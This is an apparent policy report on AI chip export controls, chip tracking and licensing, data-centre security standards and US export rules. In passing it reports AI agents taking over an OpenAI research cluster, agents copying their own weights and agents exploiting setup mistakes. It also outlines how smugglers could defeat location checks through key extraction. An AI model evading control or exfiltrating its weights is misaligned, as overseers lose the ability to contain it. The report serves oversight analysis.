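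The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, provided Congress appropriates the money.

On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the bill had changed little and that Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. As of early December, the bill is therefore very likely to become law, but both houses still have to pass the defence act and the president has to sign it. Eastland describes the requirement as location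 tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might comply by counting chips in a warehouse, without changing the chips.

Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This resembles offline licensing, but a check when a chip connects would not by itself stop one that was already running. Whether the licence expires during use will depend on the bill's details.

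### The dispute over back doors

China objected to chip tracking soon after the bill appeared. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned the company against tracking features as well as "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities".

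Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors and, within days, argued publicly against adding them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that hackers could use them to get in and that a "good" secret back door does not exist.

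This argument is strong against a hidden function, which customers cannot inspect and which could stay in millions of chips for years. It is weaker against location verification, because a chip can reveal something about its location by signing a random number, without having to accept commands or show anyone its data.

The three designs also differ in what an attacker could do. An attacker with the signing key for offline licences could keep smuggled chips running, but could not send a command to stop other people's chips. Stopping those chips would require blocking renewals until their licences ran out, which would give the authority some time to respond. Theft of the update keys for guarantee processors would be worse, because the attacker could issue new rules and block a whole fleet of chips.

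Petrie and colleagues reply to the charge of secrecy by making their design open source, so that rival countries can examine it. They would also let several states share control of the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly want several parties to approve any enforcement action. But they list as an unsolved problem how inspectors could check that a manufactured chip matches its published design. Without such a check, a customer in China could read the whole design without knowing whether the chip followed it.

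American companies could also lose customers in friendly countries because of a stop function. If the US government issued chip licences, American cloud providers might no longer qualify for the third assurance level in the European Commission's proposal, because the government could then force an interruption.

Nvidia has moved towards tracking. In December 2025, it presented Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software that monitors chips across data centres. In March 2026, its trade association still called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster, however, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

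On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to install the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software lets the Commerce Department audit which chips a provider has and where they are. It estimates location from the server's data and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

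The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as xAI's Colossus cluster ran in March 2025, which is enough to show that tracking is technically possible on a large scale. But this is little evidence of how well the software would resist a smuggler, because most customers who have installed it so far had no reason to cheat. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will inspect sites after delivery but has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or punish a customer that breaks it.

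Supporters of tracking see it as a way to sell more chips abroad. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an article on a letter from companies that back the bill, reports the argument that tracking would let sellers supply countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fearing that the chips would go on to China. Nvidia has called the diversion that authorities and journalists have uncovered "a drop in the ocean" next to the computing capacity that China already has. In March, however, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, a sum that would pay for most of a 100-megawatt data centre.

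### How a smuggler could defeat the controls

Scher and Thiergart consider the private key the main weakness of location verification. If a smuggler extracts it from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap device in Singapore can reply in the chip's place, and the landmark receives a quick reply with a valid signature. Stealing the key can also defeat a guarantee processor, because outsiders trust its statements only as long as nobody else can sign them. It would not defeat an offline licence, because the chip holds only a public key, so an attacker would have to change the stored allowance or make the chip skip the check.

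Unlike ordinary hackers, owners of smuggled chips can open the server. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires such access. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel processors. With those keys they could fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was working in its protected mode. They did not extract a key from the Nvidia chip itself, but the attack suggests that the security of even a well-designed chip may depend on weaker parts around it.

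Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that Nvidia's H100 has passed a government security test, FIPS 140-3, at the second of four levels. This level requires that tampering leave visible evidence. An inspector looking at the chip can use that evidence, but a landmark server thousands of kilometres away cannot detect it. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would erase the key during an attack, which is closer to what the highest level requires.

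A chip maker's mistake can disable a control even if nobody attacks the hardware. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally removed the limit by releasing a test version of its driver. A chip maker that used licensing to control its chips would have to keep every signed version of its firmware free of such errors, and stop owners from going back to a faulty one.

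Supporters can fairly reply that a control does not have to be perfect. If each chip has its own key and a technician needs an hour to extract it, extracting the keys from 10,000 smuggled chips would take 10,000 hours of skilled work, and chips damaged in the process would be worth less. If a chip stops responding, officials also know where to look first. Infobae reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, timed replies are the hardest of the accepted methods to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September that they were also the cheapest.

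The alternatives have weaknesses too. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers and moved labels to deceive inspectors. Using both inspections and timed replies is much better than choosing one. Timed replies would have made this deception harder because a dummy server has no key. Key theft would be harder with an inspection because someone would look at the chip.

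Controls built into AI chips are harder to defend against a hostile government than against a smuggler. Baker and colleagues judge that states will probably be able to get around controls on or next to the chip until researchers make substantial progress. They also worry that someone at a supplier's factory could put a weakness into the chip before it is sold.

Strict enforcement could also harm honest customers. Petrie and colleagues mention that a chip could be designed to run only if it can prove that it is close to a trusted landmark. Because this proof relies on fast replies, a damaged undersea cable that slowed every reply would make honest customers lose the use of their chips on the same day. A grace period would prevent this, but it would also let smugglers use their chips until it ended.

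### Chips already sold

Software can add location checks to some existing chips, as Fleet Intelligence does, and a firmware update might add a basic licence. But the owner has to install the update, and the people an authority most wants to stop would refuse. The Chip Security Act's duties begin when a company exports or transfers a chip, so they probably wouldn't cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner.

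Retrofitting hardware takes longer. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee system in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think that devices which monitor the data passing between chips could work with existing hardware, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned parts around the chip. They warn that owners may have to replace chips whose built-in security features are too weak. Either way, technicians would need access to the data centres, and an operator that lets them in will probably also obey an ordinary shutdown order.

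The controls would spread gradually as new chips are sold. If every AI chip sold from January 2029 had one, the world's AI compute doubled each year and nobody retired old chips, half of all compute would have the control after one year and three-quarters after two. That could soon constrain the training of the largest models, which relies on the newest chips. It would do much less to restrict stolen or published models, which can run on a few old chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the most advanced AI. Controlling older chips would still depend on guarding the building or cutting its cables.

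## Security standards for AI data centres in the United States

The United States has no security standard specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026 NIST, the government's standards institute, published a draft that may lead to one, and Congress has told the Defense Department to write security rules for the AI it buys. Both efforts deal mainly with hackers, thieves and disloyal staff, although the worst known damage to data centres in 2026 came from drones.

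### What attackers want

A model's weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A thief can copy the weights without removing the originals, so the owner may not notice the theft.

A saboteur might prefer to damage a model during training. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which work can resume after a fault. Someone who altered the checkpoints or the training data could make the model unreliable, and the developer might train it for weeks before noticing. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) also cites research in which attackers exploited the memory of AI chips to make a model much less accurate.

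Insiders such as employees and contractors can misuse their legitimate access, and Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too. A hostile supplier can tamper with a server, a cable or a cooling unit before it reaches the site. In a shared building, one customer may find remnants of another's data in a chip's memory if the operator has not cleared it. IAPS also warns of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures the hardware's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out its encryption keys.

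The computers that control power and cooling are another target, because an intruder could use them to stop a site without breaking into its servers. The loss of cooling had a similar effect in Daejeon.

### Drones and firebombs

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, when another drone came down nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that these measures keep out intruders but don't protect against missiles.

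Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that a region can survive the loss of one zone. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks, two payments firms and a delivery company had disruptions. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that on 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them.

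In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. The Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

These were ordinary cloud data centres. AI sites are usually much larger and so easier to hit, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The report adds that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, where it was to be the first tenant. Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing anti-drone systems next to the data centres.

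Both sides in the war in Ukraine have attacked data centres. A Russian attack on 23 September damaged one in Kyiv and interrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes on three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex, one owned by the social media firm VK, and one that Sberbank was still building. The first Yandex site hit reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). The strikes disrupted Russian AI research as well as everyday services, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

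A former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow. This concentration makes AI compute easier to regulate, but also easier for an enemy to attack.

Data centres in the United States have drawn threats and a few attacks on people. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* reports that CNN collected more than 100 police reports and found dozens of threats against data-centre sites and the officials who approve them. Few of these threats led to violence. In April a note at an Amazon building site in Manassas, Virginia, claimed that more than a dozen bombs would explode within half an hour. Workers fled, and the police found nothing.

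Two attacks that month were more serious, though nobody died in either. Someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He has pleaded not guilty. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts both as terrorism but found no sign of a coordinated campaign.

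Fences and guards are a reasonable defence against the threats seen so far in America. To guard against losing data in strikes like those in the Gulf, developers also need to keep copies of important data far from the site. But each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft. A developer can reduce that risk by encrypting the backups and storing the keys separately, though it then has to make sure that the keys survive too.

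### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades a company's security by the strongest attacker the company could probably stop. RAND describes each attacker by the people, time and money it might devote to one operation. The scale measures resistance to theft, so a drone strike could still destroy a data centre at the top level. The last column gives examples of typical measures, and each level also requires the measures from the levels below it.

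| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Software updates, passwords, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 | Two-step login, encryption, routine monitoring |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, tests by hired hackers |
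| SL4 | Capable state on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated systems for the weights, strict limits on outgoing data, close checks on staff and suppliers |
| SL5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely separate networks, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, help from government security agencies |

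The attacker's budget grows tenfold between SL1 and SL2 but a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, so a company that has reached SL4 may still be far from SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and government help.

Leading AI developers have published security targets, but none appears to have published an outside audit that places it on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections intended to stop most attackers without state backing, which corresponds roughly to SL3, but it excluded sophisticated insiders from that goal. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do.

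IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. OpenAI lost a research cluster to its own AI agents in July, which suggests that even SL3 is hard to maintain. The agents were probably faster than the disloyal employees RAND had in mind for that level, but future intruders may also have help from AI agents.

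### Making theft slower

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. A spy can memorise an algorithm or explain it over the telephone, but has to move a trillion-weight model as a file of about one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 800 seconds.

| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
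| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

If a security team took an hour to investigate an alarm, a thief could copy the whole model at the first speed but only a small fraction of it at the third. The thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. For example, storing each weight in half a byte would cut a 22-hour transfer to 11 hours, usually with some loss of model quality.

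The lowest workable limit depends on what the site does. Suppose the 100-megawatt site runs 3,000 copies of the model, and each produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at four bytes per token. The answers alone would take up 192 megabits a second, so a limit of 100 megabits a second would slow the service. Pictures, video and the extra data sent with every message would need much more. A site that only trains models has few customers to answer and could accept a far stricter limit.

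A limit on how much data can leave a data centre has to cover every route out. IAPS points out that a thief might steal model weights through the separate network that staff use to manage the servers, or through a covert channel that no one monitors. Someone could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, so searching people as they leave matters as much as limiting network traffic.

A limit also does little unless someone monitors the traffic. OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents in July, which would be enough time to send almost ten copies of the model at 100 megabits a second. A thief willing to wait could stay well below the limit and hide the transfer among ordinary traffic. The operator should therefore track how much data each account sends over weeks and investigate any total that approaches the size of a model.

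Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic in this way. The limit also gives operators more time in an emergency shutdown, because it slows an AI agent trying to copy its own weights elsewhere just as it slows a human thief. It does not prevent distillation, in which another model is trained on the first model's answers, because those answers leave the site as normal traffic.

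### NIST's draft

NIST's draft *Securing AI Data Center* (SP 800-239), by Guo and Tomlinson, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft is a first step towards them. It covers the systems people use to access, manage, run and store AI work, which it calls the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to a separate project.

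Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and divide the computing environment into four zones:

- The computing zone holds the AI chips and the fast network between them.
- The storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The access zone connects the site to users and outside data, and includes the gateway that receives requests to a model.
- The management zone is where administrators schedule jobs, monitor the system and update it.

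An AI data centre has a much busier access zone than a scientific supercomputer, because it may handle requests from the public all day while fetching documents from other companies. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to record requests and answers so that they can spot someone trying to copy a model from its answers.

The draft lists fourteen threats and challenges, including some that are not attacks, such as hardware failures. At the largest sites, hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour, and a faulty chip may give wrong results without warning. These faults make sabotage harder to detect, because staff who are used to unexplained errors may mistake a poisoned training run for a broken chip.

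The firmware threats are the most relevant to emergency shutdown. Each server has a small processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff turn the machine on and off remotely even if its main software has crashed. An operator would probably use these controllers in an orderly shutdown. An intruder who took them over could switch off thousands of servers at once, or perhaps prevent staff from doing so.

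Some malicious code can hide in the software that starts a server, where it survives a factory reset and the replacement of the hard drive. A site would have to wipe its servers before reopening after an AI emergency, but wiping them may not remove this code.

Guo and Tomlinson propose six groups of measures. They say operators should protect the access zone, monitor the whole site and build security in from the start. Operators should also continuously check every user, device and program, including those already inside the network, and use hardware that verifies software before running it and encrypts data in use. A person should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, and model training should be able to continue when equipment fails.

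This is sensible advice, but an inspector could not test a building against it. For example, the draft says that some high-security sites can limit the speed of their gateways, but it does not suggest a speed or say which sites should do it. NIST's official page for the draft lists no "control families", the groups of specific requirements that its finished standards contain. The draft also does not require the ability to shut down a model or a cluster.

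On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the practices include having ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, limiting it to a list of permitted network addresses, and running drills. The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They name the copying of model weights as a particular concern.

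These practices respond well to what went wrong at OpenAI, but they are voluntary and apply only to the organisation running the agent, not to a landlord who houses its servers. Their definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker has tricked the agent into taking. In the first minutes of an emergency, staff may not know whether an agent is acting on its own or on an attacker's instructions, so the same stop procedure should cover both.

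### Legal force and present status

SP 800-239 is not binding on private companies. NIST says that non-governmental organisations may use it voluntarily. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only with the approval of the officials responsible for those systems.

Guo and Tomlinson published the draft on 27 July and accepted comments until 25 September. The comments are subject to release under freedom-of-information law. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives some idea of what industry wanted. It urged companies to ask for flexibility, and noted that the draft calls security a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but mostly emphasises operators.

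NIST usually takes many months to finalise a first draft, so SP 800-239 is almost certainly still a draft in December 2026. Even the final version may serve only as a basis for later guidelines, which is how Guo and Tomlinson describe their analysis.

### Two plans for a fuller standard

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, reached a similar conclusion five months before NIST. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines where the assumptions behind widely used security standards, including NIST's own, fail in a single-owner data centre that trains the most advanced models. It finds that the standards work well in their intended settings, but that none was designed with AI training in mind.

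Most traffic in an ordinary office network passes through a few points where security software can inspect it. In a training cluster, huge volumes of data flow directly between chips, and inspecting all of it would slow the work or be impossible. The older standards also don't treat checkpoints saved during training as portable copies of the model, so an operator could guard the finished weights carefully but leave nearly finished ones on a storage system that hundreds of engineers can read.

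FAI wants operators to start with NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and add an "overlay", a set of changes for AI clusters. The overlay would put the management network in the most protected category and treat checkpoint storage as highly sensitive. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on an overlay NIST has already written for supercomputers, so their approach is similar to FAI's.

IAPS prefers a new standard introduced in phases. The first phase would codify current best practice, and later phases would require enough security to stop sophisticated state attackers. Meanwhile, governments would fund research into defences that still need to be developed, such as chips that leak fewer signals.

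| | NIST draft | FAI | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Computing environment for training and inference | Training sites with one owner | Planning, building and running AI data centres |
| Form of the standard | Analysis first, guidelines later | Overlay on existing controls | New standard in phases |
| Power and cooling controls | In a separate project | A gap for future standards | Mainly a supply-chain danger |
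| Defence against leading states | No defined level | Needs more than current standards offer | Goal of the later phases |

An overlay is quicker to write, and auditors already know the controls underneath it, but it may only add a few AI clauses to a document designed for offices. The phased plan sets a clearer goal, but a data centre that opens under the first phase may still be running under the third. A good first phase would therefore require shielded rooms, separate cable routes and separate power circuits from the start, even if nobody needs the full protection yet, and leave software and procedures for later.

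None of the three includes much about keeping unrelated customers online during a shutdown. This is unfortunate because the separate networks that let an operator isolate one tenant also make it harder for an intruder to move between tenants' servers.

### How voluntary advice becomes binding

NIST publications can have legal consequences through government contracts, without NIST regulating anyone. An agency refers to a publication in its purchasing rules, its contracts repeat the requirement, and contractors have to comply. Wiley Rein cites SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, which reached government contractors through federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can lose the contract and face a fraud claim.

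Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires. The framework must address risks from insiders and suppliers, as well as tampering and theft. Its strictest requirements are meant for the most capable systems, which nation-states most want to steal. The department must then amend its procurement rules, or take a similar step, to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it to follow the framework.

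The department had to give Congress a progress report by mid-June 2026. The section does not itself set installation requirements for contractors, so its effect depends on the framework and the contract terms that follow.

Those terms will have to specify which data centres the security duty covers. Suppose a developer sells the department a model that runs in a well-guarded military data centre, and also serves the same model to the public from ten commercial sites. If the contract covers only the military servers, a spy can steal the same weights from the least protected commercial site. Covering every site that holds the weights would protect them far better, but the department would then in effect be setting security rules for much of the commercial cloud, and some developers might give up the contract rather than agree to that.

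The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 required minimum standards for new data centres that federal agencies own or run, including standards for information security and for protection against power failures, physical intrusion and natural disasters. Congress set the law to lapse on 30 September 2026. Unless lawmakers renewed it, agencies are left with the general federal law on information security, which covers the buildings themselves in less detail. Either way, the effect on AI is modest, because private companies own most of the largest sites.

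States could regulate private data centres whose operators sell nothing to the federal government. State bills on data centres, such as Michigan's HB 5849, could make compliance with a NIST publication a condition of a permit or tax break. Legislators would have to specify which version applied, since the July draft contains almost nothing an inspector could check. Export licences can also carry security conditions for chips that go abroad.

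Some in Washington want to go further and make AI an official critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends this, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give companies access to federal services and tools. It might do little else, since Britain's 2024 designation set no security standards.

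### What the protection costs

Nobody has published a reliable price for an SL4 or SL5 data centre, but a rough calculation suggests that a three-month wait for security approval could cost as much as the security measures themselves. On Epoch AI's figures, the 100-megawatt site costs about $3 billion. If shielding, extra guards and separate networks add 5 per cent, they cost $150 million. If the site loses a fifth of its value each year as better chips appear, each month that it sits finished but unused while waiting for approval costs $50 million.

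On these assumptions, a three-month delay costs as much as all the extra protection. The Wall Street Journal's higher figure of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, or $5 billion for this site, would raise both costs in the same proportion. A late or frequently changing standard could therefore cost companies more than a strict one they know before they start building.

Running costs are harder to control. FAI warns that lost computing time complicates the decision to stop and investigate a suspected intrusion. If 50,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, pausing the whole cluster for a day costs $2.4 million. If the model weights are worth $300 million to the developer and a pause would prevent their theft, pausing is worth the cost when the chance of a real theft is above 0.8 per cent. For most alarms the chance is probably lower, so an operator needs a way to isolate a few racks before it considers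 stopping the whole cluster.

When a developer decides how much to spend on security, it leaves out much of the harm that theft of a model could cause. A hostile state or criminal gang could use the stolen model to attack people who have no dealings with the developer. IAPS argues that private firms will therefore spend too little on security, which is a good reason for the government to require a minimum level of security or pay part of the cost.

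SL3 is a reasonable minimum wherever a developer keeps the weights of an advanced model, including rented space and backup sites. The highest level should not be required everywhere, because many data centres hold nothing that a determined state would spend $1 billion to steal. Even a very expensive building may fail against such a state, since IAPS notes that foreign spies frequently break into high-security government systems. The strictest protection should go to the few sites that hold the most dangerous models, and developers should keep those models out of other buildings until the protection there is good enough.

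## Export licences, customer checks and reporting rules in the United States

American law sets no security standard for most private data centres in the United States, but it gives the government some influence over data centres abroad because their operators want American chips. The Commerce Department can block a chip export or approve it on conditions that bind the receiving site. The federal government has also considered requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and companies to report their largest computing clusters. Many of these rules have lapsed or never took effect. The most important rule in force in December 2026 covers remote chip rental and is less than a month old.

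Heim and colleagues describe four roles a cloud provider could play for a government: security (protecting the models and data it holds), record keeping (tracking who uses how much compute), verification (checking who its customers are and whether they follow the rules), and enforcement (cutting off customers that don't). The American tools differ mainly in which of these roles they cover.

### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

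The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added many other countries a year later. In October 2024 Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), offered foreign data centres a shortcut. A site outside the arms-embargoed countries could apply to become a "validated end user", and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a new licence each time. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required applicants to describe:

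- the physical and digital security of each building, such as round-the-clock monitoring
- which employees could enter the site or log in to its systems
- a cybersecurity plan, including compliance with the relevant NIST standards
- plans for logging activity, vetting staff, and investigating and reporting incidents
- how a cloud provider set up its tenants' systems and controlled their access
- how the site would keep prohibited suppliers and technology out
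- its current and potential customers, and how much compute each kind of use needed

The applicant's government also had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. If BIS and the other departments involved approved the application, a letter listed the conditions. These could include security measures, inspections by American officials, a ban on access for people working for blacklisted organisations, and a limit on the compute sold to countries of concern. Twice a year the data centre had to report which chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were.

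The programme covered all four of Heim and colleagues' capacities, at least on paper, but the published rule set no minimum for most of them. It gave round-the-clock monitoring as an example and left the requirements to a letter written for each site. BIS could therefore ask more of a risky site, but outsiders could not judge how strict the programme was. The rule did not list a shutdown capability among its conditions. BIS expected only about ten applications.

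### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to the whole world. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Eighteen allies could still buy chips fairly freely, and small orders were exempt.

The rule split the data-centre programme into two parts, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company from the United States or a close ally could get one authorisation to build in most of the world, provided it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in one such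 country, more than the 100-megawatt site holds. Other companies could get approval for particular locations, up to a set size.

The new version also accounted for cases where one firm owns a data centre while others guard it, own the chips, protect the software or use the compute. This was an improvement, because a condition on the building's owner achieves little if a tenant controls the servers.

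The detailed security requirements were in a supplement to the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) gave them a year for three paragraphs. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) dates the baseline security obligations to January 2026. Two days before the May deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

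A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion rule therefore remained in effect for eighteen months after the government had abandoned it.

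### Sales to China and the Gulf

While the replacement was pending, the administration made it easier to sell some chips to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, officials review applications for chips roughly comparable to the H200 case by case, instead of presuming they will deny them. The H200 is a successor to the H100 with more memory.

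Under the conditions in the Federal Register text, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers rigorously, so that prohibited organisations cannot use the chips remotely. American officials will find this hard to verify, because they would need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect the site.

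In the Gulf, the administration negotiated with governments and individual companies. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi complex in May 2025. That November, Commerce authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements that its announcement did not spell out. The rules of November 2026 require a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless every party to the transaction is on a list of approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The negotiated conditions could be stricter than the general ones, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are.

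### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving customers in China. BIS (2026) says its new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", will stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and finally repealed the Diffusion rule, along with the validated end-user programme for data centres and the control on model weights.

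A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to a company with a parent there. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second:

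*2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips*

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure from TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of their theoretical 8-bit speed, 750 H100s would need more than five years to do the 10²⁶ calculations that California's SB 1047 used as its threshold, but they could run 46 copies of a trillion-weight model at once. The limit therefore does much more to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model abroad than to stop it from using one.

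Sites that share work or data count together. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, though it would have trouble using them all for one training run.

The rule can also apply to chips already installed. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign site that starts providing such access after it receives its chips must get authorisation from BIS. Sites with existing arrangements have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027. If BIS refused, the data centre would have to cut the customer back to 750 chips or risk penalties and the loss of future supplies, but it could still run all its chips for other customers.

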